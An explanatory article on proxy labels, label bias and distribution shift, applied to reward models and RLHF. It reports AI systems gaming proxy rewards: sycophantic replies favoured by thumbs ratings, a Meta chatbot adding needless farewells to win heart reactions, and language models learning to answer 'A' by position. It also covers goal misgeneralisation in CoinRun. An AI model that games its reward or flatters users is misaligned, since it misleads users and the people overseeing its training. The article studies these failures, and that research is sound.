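# Proxy Labels and Intended Targets Under Distribution Shift, with Application to Reward Specification in AI

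## Targets, labels and rewards

In machine learning, a proxy label is a measurable quantity that engineers train a system on because the thing they care about is impossible or impractical to observe. For example, a company might build a chat assistant to solve its customers' problems. It learns whether the advice worked only days later, if at all, because few customers write back. So it trains the assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead. These ratings are often a fair guide, but a customer may reward a friendly reply that turns out to be wrong, or mark down a correct one that brings bad news about a refund. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training of a ChatGPT update, and acknowledges that such feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

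The input (X) is the customer's message and the conversation before it. A label is the value attached to a training example for the system to learn from. The intended target (Y*) is what the makers want the system to predict or achieve, in this case a solved problem, and the proxy label (Y) is the thumb. Google's introductory page *Datasets* contrasts proxy labels with direct labels, which are identical to what the model predicts. For a model that predicts who owns a bicycle, a column headed "bicycle owner" is a direct label and a subscription to a bicycle magazine is a proxy. Direct labels rarely exist in higher-stakes settings. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists medical cost as a proxy for medical need, and re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending.

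### Measuring the target, then predicting the measurement

Training on a proxy involves two steps that people usually treat as one. In the measurement step, developers choose a recorded label, Y, to stand for the target, Y*. In the prediction step, they fit a model to predict Y from the input, X. The measurement process, P(Y|Y*,X), is the probability of a given label, given the true value of the target and the input. An example is the probability that a user gives a thumbs-up to a charming reply that didn't solve the problem.

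The prediction step is ordinary statistics. The measurement step rests on assumptions, because the data don't include Y* and so can't be used to fit the link between Y and Y*. Guerdan and colleagues point out that developers often make these assumptions without noticing, by treating Y as if it were Y*. Of 72 experiments they reviewed on people making decisions with the help of predictive models, 66 relied on the assumption that label and target were equivalent, along with two other simplifications.

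Developers usually check a trained model by measuring its accuracy on held-out data, which are examples they kept out of training. Suppose the held-out data are 100 conversations in which the assistant solved 70 problems. Customers pressed thumbs-up 80 times, 60 of them for a solved problem and 20 for a pleasant reply that solved nothing. They pressed thumbs-down 20 times, for 10 solved problems and 10 unsolved ones. A model that predicts every thumb correctly has a held-out accuracy of 100%, but its predictions match whether the problem was solved in only 70 cases. If the thumbs had matched in only 40 cases, the model's held-out accuracy would still be 100%, because the held-out set contains thumbs and no record of which problems were solved.

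Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from earlier work by Chouldechova and others. In it, one imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what concerns remain. Those concerns are mostly about measurement, and greater accuracy can't remove them.

In a similar case at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether users of the company's chatbot would attach a heart emoji to a reply (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which live users gave hearts, which is excellent by the prediction standard. But the same model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

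### Rewards, policies and learning from human feedback

A customer needs a reply, and a model that predicts thumbs ratings doesn't write one. Engineers often use reinforcement learning to train a system that acts. The system tries something, the result receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The system under training is called the policy, a rule that gives a probability π(a|x) to each answer a for a prompt x. The reward serves the same role as the proxy label and can diverge from the target in the same way.

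For many tasks, nobody can write a suitable reward by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A simple formula over its sensor readings will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what people wanted. They instead learned the reward from people. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better clip, usually in three to five seconds. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback. Others had tried the idea on simpler problems before Christiano and colleagues made it work with deep neural networks.

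Applied to language models, the method goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out its standard form. Developers begin with a model that they have already fine-tuned on good example answers. They sample two or more answers to the same prompt from it and ask a person which is better. To the collected comparisons they then fit a reward model, usually a language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single score r(x,a). The fit assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores:

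P(a₁ preferred to a₂ | x) = σ(r(x,a₁) − r(x,a₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The reward model can therefore rank two answers to a prompt, but its score for a single answer has no absolute meaning.

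In the last step, the developers adjust the policy to earn a high score from the reward model, at a price for drifting away from a reference policy π_ref, typically the fine-tuned model they started with:

maximise, over π: (average of r(x,a)) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a given prompt, the divergence is the average of log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) over answers drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy favours answers that the reference policy rarely gave. The number τ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the reference policy gives a soothing apology half the time and a working fix the other half, and the reward model scores the apology 2 points higher. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty then gives the apology 88% of the time if τ is 1 and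 62% of the time if τ is 4.

As Liu and colleagues explain, the penalty guards against a policy that exploits weaknesses in the reward model. It does so only by limiting how far the policy moves. In the example, equal moves towards the fix and the apology would incur the same penalty, so the scores alone determine which way the policy moves.

In this pipeline, a person's choice between two answers is the measurement, and the reward model predicts that choice. A developer who tests the reward model against held-out comparisons therefore checks the prediction, but not whether the choices measure what people want. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the general point that a reward model learned from feedback remains a proxy for what people want, so a gap between the two would persist even if the optimisation worked perfectly.

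### Reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation

When a trained system behaves badly, scoring the behaviour with the original reward can help identify the cause. A high score points to reward misspecification, meaning that the reward ranks some outcomes differently from the intended target. If the score is low but the system still acts with evident skill, goal misgeneralisation is more likely. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines this as the case where an agent in new conditions still acts capably but earns little of the reward it was trained on and appears to optimise a different one.

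The support assistant could fail in either way. If it is trained on thumbs-up ratings, it may learn to soothe customers rather than solve their problems. Suppose instead that the company could check perfectly whether each problem was solved, but every customer in the training data had forgotten a password. An assistant that always sent a reset link would get full marks in training. It would also answer a billing dispute with a fluent message containing a reset link, which would fail the same check.

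Meta's use of heart reactions as a reward illustrates misspecification. Han and colleagues trained a system with three rewards, for predicted heart reactions, helpfulness and safety, and a KL penalty. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 28%, from a base of roughly one message in a thousand, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and some of these replies came in conversations that the user had given no sign of ending. Users tend to give a heart as a closing gesture, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The system had improved according to its reward, but any reader could see that some of its farewells were needless. The size of the loss in helpfulness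 is less certain, because the helpfulness score is itself the output of a reward model fitted to annotators' judgements.

The usual example of goal misgeneralisation is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any, exactly as the designers want. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but they generally ignored the coin and picked it up only by accident. A later paper on the game, *CoinRun* (2023), reported that a baseline that moved right at random got the coin 55.5% of the time, and that a normally trained agent did less than 4 percentage points better.

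On the training levels, "go right" and "get the coin" earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either rule. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyse an idealised model that mixes several fixed policies and learns only their weights. They prove that training eliminates every policy that earns less than the best one. Among policies tied for best, whichever starts with more weight increases its lead. A small initial bias, perhaps towards the simpler rule, can therefore determine which rule the agent learns.

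They also built a language model to show how severe this failure can be. They planted two behaviours in it, each of which made it answer questions under one heading and refuse them under another. Training it with a reward for correct answers under the first heading raised accuracy there from 0.40 to 0.63, but cut accuracy to zero on identical questions under the second. Because the behaviours were planted, the result shows that such a failure is possible but is little evidence of how common it is.

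The two faults call for different repairs. At Meta, the reward had to change, because training on a wider range of conversations under the same reward would still have favored farewells. Han and colleagues found that a third of the weight on hearts still brought 9.7% more of them and reduced helpfulness by 4%. They suggest rewarding hearts only where the helpfulness score is high. In CoinRun, the reward could not be improved, but more varied levels helped. Langosco and colleagues got far better results after placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels. An appendix to *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents coped with coins anywhere in the level after training with coins scattered over its last fifth. *CoinRun* describes a repair that used no new reward information, in which an agent that had stored images from 50 levels of the new kind then reached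 the coin 71.7% of the time.

A little variety in training is not always enough. In a maze game that Langosco and colleagues also tried, agents kept heading for the usual corner until the goal's position varied over quite a large region in training. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, found a similar problem in language models. They trained several on multiple-choice arithmetic problems where the right answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but on 135 test questions with the options shuffled, the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 0.82 to 0.31, while its share of A answers rose from 0.26 to 0.94. Some larger models were barely affected. Further training on shuffled questions reversed much of the effect on arithmetic, but two runs of a smaller model still chose A about 84% of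 the time on a set of 50 questions from other subjects. Shah and colleagues see a deeper difficulty, which is that developers have to guess in advance which features of the training data will later vary.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a model's bad behaviour comes from faulty labels or from misgeneralisation. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues first suspected misgeneralisation, guessing that training had included too few harmful requests to distinguish "be informative" from "be informative when it does no harm". But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice. One of the model's developers guessed that the labellers had disagreed with each other. Adding more such requests to training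 would fix the problem if most labellers would have marked the answer down, but would teach the model to give the advice more reliably if most would have marked it up.

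## Choosing a label and testing it before training

Developers can find many of a label's faults before they train a model on it. They write down the target and the decision the model will inform, list possible labels for the target, and diagram how each label is produced. They then test the candidates and record their remaining assumptions. In a well-known case from American hospitals, developers chose a label that looked sensible and was easy to obtain, but using it directed help away from Black patients.

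### Health cost as a label for medical need

Many American health systems run programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complex needs. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help select patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a typical one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. It predicted a patient's health costs from the previous year's insurance claims, and hospitals treated a high predicted cost as a sign of high medical need.

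Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but these researchers had the algorithm's inputs and scores, as well as data on the patients' later health. Their main sample came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those who scored above the 55th.

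Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients who had the same score. If the score measured need equally well in both groups, the two groups would be equally ill on average. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to reach the threshold. They estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

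The problem was the label. Black patients have less access to care, so American health care spends less on them than on equally ill White patients, and even a perfect forecast of cost would understate their needs. This shortfall appears only when equally ill patients are compared. Average annual spending in the sample was higher for Black patients ($8,442) than for White patients ($7,540), but Black patients also had more chronic conditions (an average of 1.9, compared with 1.2).

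The researchers took their finding to the manufacturer. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the company confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of chronic conditions. The new label cut the bias by 86% on one measure, though the news site HealthExec reports 84%.

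Either figure is a large improvement from changing the label alone. But the study's overall measure of health was also a count of chronic conditions, so a label that includes this count would be expected to do well on it. A condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, and the Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year against 4.9. If some of their illnesses went undiagnosed, the count would also understate their needs.

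### Writing down the target and the decision

Cost was a proxy for medical need, which was itself a proxy for benefit from the programme. A hospital wants to give places to the patients who would benefit most, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. A patient with several incurable conditions might have great needs but gain little from an extra appointment. Developers who write the target as "benefit from the programme" will notice that a better measure of need does not test whether the neediest patients benefit most.

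The written target should also state what treatment the person receives, because treatment can change the outcome. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes a case from 1995, when Rich Caruana was helping to build models that would advise doctors on which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The models predicted whether a patient would die, using recorded deaths as labels. Caruana's neural network did well by the usual standard. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it rated the one who died as the higher risk 86% of the time. But another model, trained on the same data, learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

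The rule was true of the records because doctors gave asthmatic patients more care, often admitting them straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. Suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients would die under ordinary care but only 5% die in intensive care, while 10% of other patients die under ordinary care. In the records, asthmatic patients then appear to have half the risk of other patients. A hospital that admitted patients with the highest predicted risk first would give asthmatic patients the lowest priority, even though they would be twice as likely as other patients to die under ordinary care.

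The deaths had been counted correctly, so cleaning the data wouldn't have helped. The doctors wanted to know who would die if all patients received the same care, but the deaths in the records had happened under unequal care. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias. It differs from label bias, where the label doesn't match the actual state of affairs, as when a diagnostic test misses a disease.

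Tal suggests that designers ask what the labels in the data reflect, what the designers intended them to reflect, and how that differs from the target as its users define it. In the pneumonia model, the labels reflect recorded deaths, the designers intended them to reflect actual deaths, and the users' target is deaths under equal care. Designers seldom compare the intended label with the users' target, perhaps because they believe the two are the same.

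Tal argues that even an accurate record of deaths is only a stand-in for the quantity doctors need. This responds to a possible objection that a model's job is to find patterns in the actual world, and that the pneumonia model did so correctly. Tal's argument is convincing for admissions, because doctors would use the prediction to change who gets care. It would be much weaker for a hospital that only wanted to forecast next month's deaths under its existing rules, since recorded deaths are the right label for that.

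"Equal care" doesn't specify which care. For an admission decision, the useful quantity is the patient's risk of death if sent home, perhaps alongside the risk if admitted. Guerdan and colleagues show how the wording depends on the decision. A school that offers tutoring needs to know how likely a student is to fail without it, while a bank that offers loans needs to know how likely an applicant is to default after receiving one.

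### Listing candidates before seeing their scores

Most organisations hold several records that could serve as a label. A child welfare agency, for example, may track confirmed allegations of abuse, repeat referrals, foster care placements and hospital stays. Developers have to assess each candidate's relevance, meaning how faithfully it represents the target, and its performance, meaning how well a model can predict that label. Standard software can measure performance, but developers have to judge relevance themselves.

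In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested how this imbalance affects people's choices. Their 48 participants had science or engineering backgrounds and had taken at least a machine learning course or tutorial. Using a survey of college students during the COVID-19 pandemic, participants chose a label for harm to academic performance in one task and for harm to mental health in the other. For each task, they could use one of ten yes-or-no survey outcomes or join two with "or", which gave 55 candidates. When a participant picked a candidate, the software trained a model on it and reported the model's sensitivity, the share of students with that label that the model correctly identified.

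Each participant used two of four versions of the software, one per task. The basic version made no recommendations. The others ranked the candidates by performance, relevance, or both. To score relevance, the researchers used a language model to compare each label's wording with the target's.

People who saw the performance ranking chose labels that models predicted well but that were less relevant than those chosen by people who saw relevance scores. People who got no recommendations did the same, tending to start with relevant labels and then drift towards labels with higher sensitivity. The average gap in relevance was more than one standard deviation, yet participants in every condition described their final choice as "moderately relevant". Guo and colleagues use the term "performance bias" for this tendency to choose labels that models predict well over more relevant ones.

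The result could look circular, because the researchers judged the choices by the same relevance scores that the software had shown to some participants. So they also scored relevance from the participants' own comparisons of pairs of labels, using the Bradley–Terry model that underlies reward models, and found the same pattern. The study is good evidence that people can drift in this way, but little evidence of how often experienced professionals do, because the participants were students and the researchers had picked survey outcomes for which relevance and performance conflicted.

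An easy precaution is to rank the candidate labels by relevance before training anything. The team can still give up some relevance later for a good reason. Guo and colleagues give the example of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A warning 12 hours ahead would be more useful to doctors than one 3 hours ahead, but the early signs are sparse, so a model that gives a later but more reliable warning may help patients more. With a written ranking, the team at least knows what it gave up. Showing both scores need not slow people down. Participants who saw the combined ranking took 286 seconds on average, compared with 402 seconds with no recommendations, although the statistical evidence for that difference was weak.

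### Drawing how each label arises

The next step is to draw a diagram of what causes each candidate label. Guerdan and colleagues draw arrows between the inputs (X), the decision (D), the target (Y*), the label (Y), and any information that people can see but the model can't (Z). They identify five ways a proxy label can mislead: measurement error, intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding.

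It helps to ask early whether the decision can change the outcome. Guessing how many jelly beans are in a picture doesn't affect the number of beans, and in tasks like this, measurement error is the only one of the five that can arise. Most real uses involve decisions that do change outcomes, such as treating a patient or granting a loan, and there all five can arise.

Measurement error is a systematic difference between the label and the target. Employers often use managers' reviews as a label for job performance. If managers give confident speakers higher marks than their work deserves, a model trained on the reviews will favour confident speakers too.

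Intervention effects occur when past decisions changed the outcomes in the data, as they did for the pneumonia patients. If a school tutors its weakest students, few of them may fail, and a model trained on those results would underestimate the risk to similar students who get no tutoring. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such models systematically underestimate the risk to high-risk people who respond best to help. These are often the people a programme is mainly meant to find.

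A decision can also change what the label means. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) used the hospital data to compare patients inside and outside the care programme. Among patients outside it, the cost label wrongly marked 37% of those without high need as high-need and missed 39% of those with high need. Among patients in the programme, those rates were 64% and 13%. The difference is consistent with closer supervision in the programme, which leads to more bills for patients at any level of need.

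These error rates can be put into a simple formula. If p is the true share of patients with high need, α is the rate of false alarms and β is the rate of misses, then

share of patients with a high-cost label = (1 − β) · p + α · (1 − p)

Suppose 30% of patients inside the programme and 30% of those outside it have high need. The label would mark 71% of those inside as needy, but 44% of those outside. If an analyst used the error rates for the whole population, 37% and 38%, to estimate the true share inside the programme from the 71%, they would get an impossible answer of about 136%.

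Selective labels arise when an outcome is visible only after certain decisions. For example, a child welfare agency may find out whether a case would lead to foster care only if it investigates. The cases it screens out have no label, so a model can't learn from them directly.

Selection bias makes the missing cases more harmful. If an agency investigated cases at random, it would have less data, but the data would still represent all its cases. Courts don't release defendants at random, and where judges denied bail more often to some groups, the re-arrest records contain fewer people from those groups. Models then predict re-arrest less accurately for them. Analysts can give the few recorded cases more weight, but this usually assumes that the model has all the information that influenced the judges.

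Confounding occurs when something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome. A doctor might treat a patient urgently after seeing an alarming heart trace. If the hospital's database records the treatment and the death but not the trace, urgent treatment can appear dangerous because the sickest patients received it. The pneumonia records included asthma, so an analyst could at least compare asthmatic patients who received different care. That comparison is impossible for an unrecorded heart trace, and standard causal methods can't fully remove the problem.

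Guerdan and colleagues designed the diagram for predictive tools and left out text generation and reinforcement learning, but a rough version is still useful for the customer-support assistant. Only some customers click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the ratings may over-represent people who are delighted or furious.

### Testing the candidates

Some labels fail a basic test of reliability because the same case can get a different label when another person judges it or the same person judges it again. When Guo and colleagues asked four students to compare the relevance of labels, the students' agreement was 0.45 for mental health and 0.49 for academic performance, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Even a reliable label can be a poor measure of the intended target, as when a hospital bill is used to measure illness. Two clerks would copy the same total from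 the bill, but that doesn't make the total a good measure of how sick the patient is.

In the Oracle Test, developers imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly. The test would have led them to the right concern in both medical cases. A model that predicted cost perfectly would still give low scores to sick patients on whom the system spends little, and one that predicted deaths perfectly would still rank asthmatic patients too low. Guerdan and colleagues describe how Green and Chen, who study how courts use risk scores, applied the test. Even with a perfect forecast of a defendant's future conduct, a judge would still have to decide how much weight to give the defendant's liberty.

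The test requires no extra resources, but it can only reveal possible problems that someone in the room thinks of. In the pneumonia project, the computer scientists learned the likely reason for the asthma rule by talking to doctors. The test also doesn't show how large a problem is, so a team could spend months on a small one.

In outcome cross-validation, developers train a model on one candidate label and check its predictions against other outcomes that should also reflect the target. A child welfare agency might train on repeat referrals, then check whether children with high scores were also more likely to be hospitalized or placed in foster care. Developers can also check an outcome that should be unrelated to the target. If predicted job performance closely follows employees' height, something is wrong with the label.

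The check is much more informative when developers run it separately for different groups. By some measures of predictive accuracy, cost looked like an effective stand-in for health, and the problem became clear when Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients at the same score. But two outcomes can agree because they share a fault. A model trained on all re-arrests may also predict re-arrests for violent crime, yet both kinds of re-arrest depend on where the police patrol. And when two outcomes disagree, the comparison alone can't show which is closer to the target.

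In a sensitivity analysis, developers ask how wrong the label would have to be to overturn their conclusion. Suppose a label marks 30 of 100 patients in one town and 25 of 100 in another as having high need, and every patient it marks does have high need. The first town seems needier, but if the label misses nobody there and a sixth of the needy patients in the second town, the true numbers are equal. If it misses more than a sixth, the second town has more needy patients. In Guerdan and colleagues' re-analysis, the cost label missed 38% of needy patients across the whole population, so a difference of one sixth between towns is plausible.

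Such an analysis shows how much error a conclusion can tolerate, but not how much error there actually is. It covers only the kinds of error the analyst chose to vary. A conclusion might hold when the analyst varies missed cases or selection bias alone, yet fail when both occur together. Guerdan and colleagues call for methods that vary several sources of bias at once.

Synthetic data let developers check a model against a target they defined themselves. They might generate imaginary patients with known levels of need, produce a bill for each patient from a rule with built-in errors, and train a model on the bills. They can then count how many high-need patients the model identifies. The test can mislead if the rule is unrealistic. For example, if the developers assume that billing errors are random when the errors actually depend on access to care, a bad label can pass. Guerdan and colleagues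 add that researchers often design synthetic data to contain the problem their own method solves.

### Why extra inputs can make decisions worse

Giving a model every available input can backfire when the label is biased. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that an extra input may help a model predict the label while making it worse at predicting the target. Developers often include every input because they expect the model to ignore the useless ones, which is reasonable when the label is the target.

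Their main example is arrests as a label for crime. Suppose police catch half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a fifth in another. Ann lives in the heavily policed area and Bob in the lightly policed one, and each has one past arrest. That arrest suggests about two past offences for Ann and five for Bob. If each person's number of offences then moves halfway towards an average of four, Ann will commit 3 offences and Bob 4.5. But Ann can expect 1.5 arrests and Bob 0.9. A model that uses their neighbourhoods will correctly predict more arrests for Ann, and a judge who reads the prediction as a forecast of crime will detain the wrong person. A model without that information would give them the same score.

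The mathematics shows when this happens. Take a model that predicts the label Y from the inputs X, and a larger one that also uses an extra input Z. Among people with the same X, let V be the average variance of the larger model's predictions, which measures how far Z moves them. Let C be the average covariance of those predictions with the target Y*, which measures how far Z moves them in the right direction. For models that predict Y as well as their inputs allow, adding Z changes the mean squared error on the target by

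V − 2C

The extra input Z improves predictions of the target only if C is more than half of V. If the label is the target, or differs from it only by independent random noise, C equals V and the error falls by V. If Z moves the predictions but has no relation to the target among people with the same X, C is zero and the error rises by V. If Z moves the predictions in the wrong direction, C is negative and the error rises by more than V.

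Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a simpler rule for cases where Z is a single input that enters the model linearly. Developers should leave Z out if its correlations with the label and the target have opposite signs among people who are alike on the other inputs. Developers can calculate the correlation with the label from their data, but they usually have to make an assumption about the correlation with the target, because the target isn't in the data.

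The researchers tried this on records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. One model predicted re-arrest from age and past arrests, and a larger one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knows who reoffended, so the researchers simulated future crimes under a range of assumptions. The smaller model predicted the simulated crimes better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere. The larger model did better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The experiment shows that the choice between the models depends on what one believes about reoffending in heavily policed areas, but it can't settle whether a court should use location.

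Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could test the idea more directly on the hospital data, which include measures of health as well as cost. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and a smaller one with 128, which left out past spending and demographic details such as race. They then compared how many patients each model found who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model found more at every programme size they tried, and it also enrolled more Black patients. The public version of the data is synthetic, built to resemble the original records, so the exact patient counts are less informative than the direction of the result.

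A hospital with only a cost label could therefore still improve its choices by removing inputs that mainly predict spending. If it gets a better label, it should reconsider those inputs, because the reason for removing them was the cost label's bias.

### Recording the assumptions

Some assumptions will remain after all these tests, and developers should write them down because they won't be visible in the finished model. For each assumption, developers should record the evidence for it and what would show it to be wrong. For the hospital's cost label, they would record their beliefs that the neediest patients gain most from the programme and that equally ill patients cost the same, along with their reason for including past spending as an input. They can later check some entries against an audit sample, a set of cases where they measure both the target and the label.

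Tal finds a good example of this in the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free of all outside disturbance, which no laboratory can produce. Physicists therefore estimate how far each atomic clock departs from that ideal. When they calibrate an ordinary clock against an atomic one, they include that estimated error in the ordinary clock's stated accuracy. A developer could likewise report a model's accuracy on the label together with an estimate of how far the label departs from the target.

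Each entry also needs a date and the conditions under which it held. The cost label's error rates were very different inside and outside the care programme, so a hospital that doubled the programme's places would change the overall relation between cost and need, even if its patients were just as ill as before.

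## Working out what has changed: the inputs, the target or the measurement

Suppose 62% of customers gave the support assistant a thumbs-up when the company collected its training data, and 69% do a few months later. The assistant may be solving more problems, customers may have become more generous towards replies that don't help, or the company may have gained a different kind of customer. Each explanation calls for a different response, so the developers need to find out what has changed.

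### Three factors that can change separately

For the support assistant, the probability of any combination of message (X), outcome (Y*) and thumb (Y) is

P(X, Y*, Y) = P(X) · P(Y*|X) · P(Y|Y*,X)

This follows from the definition of conditional probability. Multiplying P(X) by P(Y*|X) gives the joint probability of an input and its outcome, and multiplying that by P(Y|Y*,X) gives the joint probability of the input, outcome and label. If 30% of conversations are about refunds, the assistant solves the problem in half of those, and the customer presses thumbs-up in 80% of the solved ones, then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 12% of all conversations are solved refund problems with a thumbs-up.

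The formula holds for any data and requires no causal assumptions. It is useful because each factor can change while the other two stay the same. In covariate shift, only P(X) changes. After a price rise, for example, refund requests might grow from 30% to 50% of messages, while the assistant solves the same share of each kind of problem and customers rate it as before. In a target change, P(Y*|X) changes. If the company tightens its refund rules, the same reply to the same message may no longer get the customer's money back. In a measurement shift, P(Y|Y*,X) changes. If a redesigned app makes customers press a thumb to close the chat window, more of them may press thumbs-up whether or not the reply helped.

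*Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (Choi, 2026) uses the same three factors to describe air-quality monitoring. The inputs are weather conditions, the target is the pollution level measured by an accurate reference instrument, and the label is the reading from a cheap sensor. Hotter weather, a cleaner city and an ageing sensor could each change the readings.

A system trained on thumbs ratings learns P(Y|X), the chance of a thumbs-up for a given message. As with the hospital's cost label, that chance depends on both the target and how it is measured. A change in P(Y|X), which is concept shift in the label, can therefore come from a change in either or both, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which.

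*proxymate* (2026) distinguishes measurement error, which can exist without any shift, from a change in conditions that breaks the past relation between label and target. Developers can allow for a constant error once they have measured it, but that measurement may be out of date after a shift.

### Telling a target change from a measurement shift

Medical imaging has a well-studied form of measurement shift. Hospitals in an international project may follow slightly different rules for marking a tumour on a scan, or one may employ trainees where another employs senior radiologists, so the same scan would get different labels. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call this annotation shift and define it as a change in P(Y|X), where Y is the annotation. If the radiologists see only the scan, the true tumour, Y*, can influence their label only through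 the scan, so P(Y|Y*,X) equals P(Y|X) and annotation shift is the same as measurement shift. In practice, radiologists often also know about blood tests or an earlier diagnosis, and a change in that information could change their labels too.

A model trained on one hospital's tumour outlines would score badly against outlines from a hospital with different drawing rules, even if it located tumours as well as before.

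Whether a shift has changed the target or only the measurement depends on how the target is defined. Dive into Deep Learning's chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the diagnostic criteria for mental illness as an example of concept shift. Suppose a clinic predicts which patients meet the current criteria for a disorder, and the profession reduces the required duration of symptoms from four weeks to two. A patient with three weeks of symptoms now meets the criteria and previously didn't, so the target has changed even though the patient is the same. But suppose the clinic wants to predict who would benefit from treatment and uses the diagnosis as a proxy label. The new criteria don't affect whether the patient would benefit, so only the measurement has changed. Developers can't tell these cases apart if they never wrote down their target.

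A change in the world can also change the target, even when definitions stay the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) describes cloudy patches on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards, because the likely cause had changed. At a hospital that was slow to adopt the new diagnosis, the target would have changed first and the measurement later, when doctors began to use the new label.

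### Label shift and the direction of cause

The inputs and the target can also be split the other way round:

P(X) · P(Y*|X) = P(Y*) · P(X|Y*)

The right-hand side multiplies the frequency of each outcome, P(Y*), by the distribution of inputs given that outcome, P(X|Y*). In label shift, P(Y*) changes while P(X|Y*) stays the same. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2023), in *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift*, give the example of pneumonia in the flu season, when many more patients have the disease but its symptoms are much the same.

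The number of changes a developer finds can depend on the choice of factors. Suppose 5% of a clinic's patients have pneumonia in summer and 20% in winter. All year round, 80% of patients with pneumonia have a cough and fever, as do 10% of the others. The share of patients with a cough and fever rises from 13.5% in summer to 24% in winter, and the chance that such a patient has pneumonia rises from 30% to 67%. A developer who uses the factors P(X) and P(Y*|X) therefore finds that both have changed. With P(Y*) and P(X|Y*), only P(Y*) has changed, so the developer can update the model by changing a single number, the share of patients with pneumonia.

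It is usually better to start from the cause. Diseases cause symptoms, so a clinic can reasonably expect the symptoms of pneumonia to stay the same when the number of cases rises. Diagnosing pneumonia from its symptoms is an anticausal task, because it predicts a cause from its effect. In a causal task, which predicts an effect from its cause, P(Y*|X) is more likely to stay the same when the inputs change. Neither expectation is guaranteed to hold. For example, in what Castro and colleagues call "manifestation shift", a disease affects the body differently in a new population.

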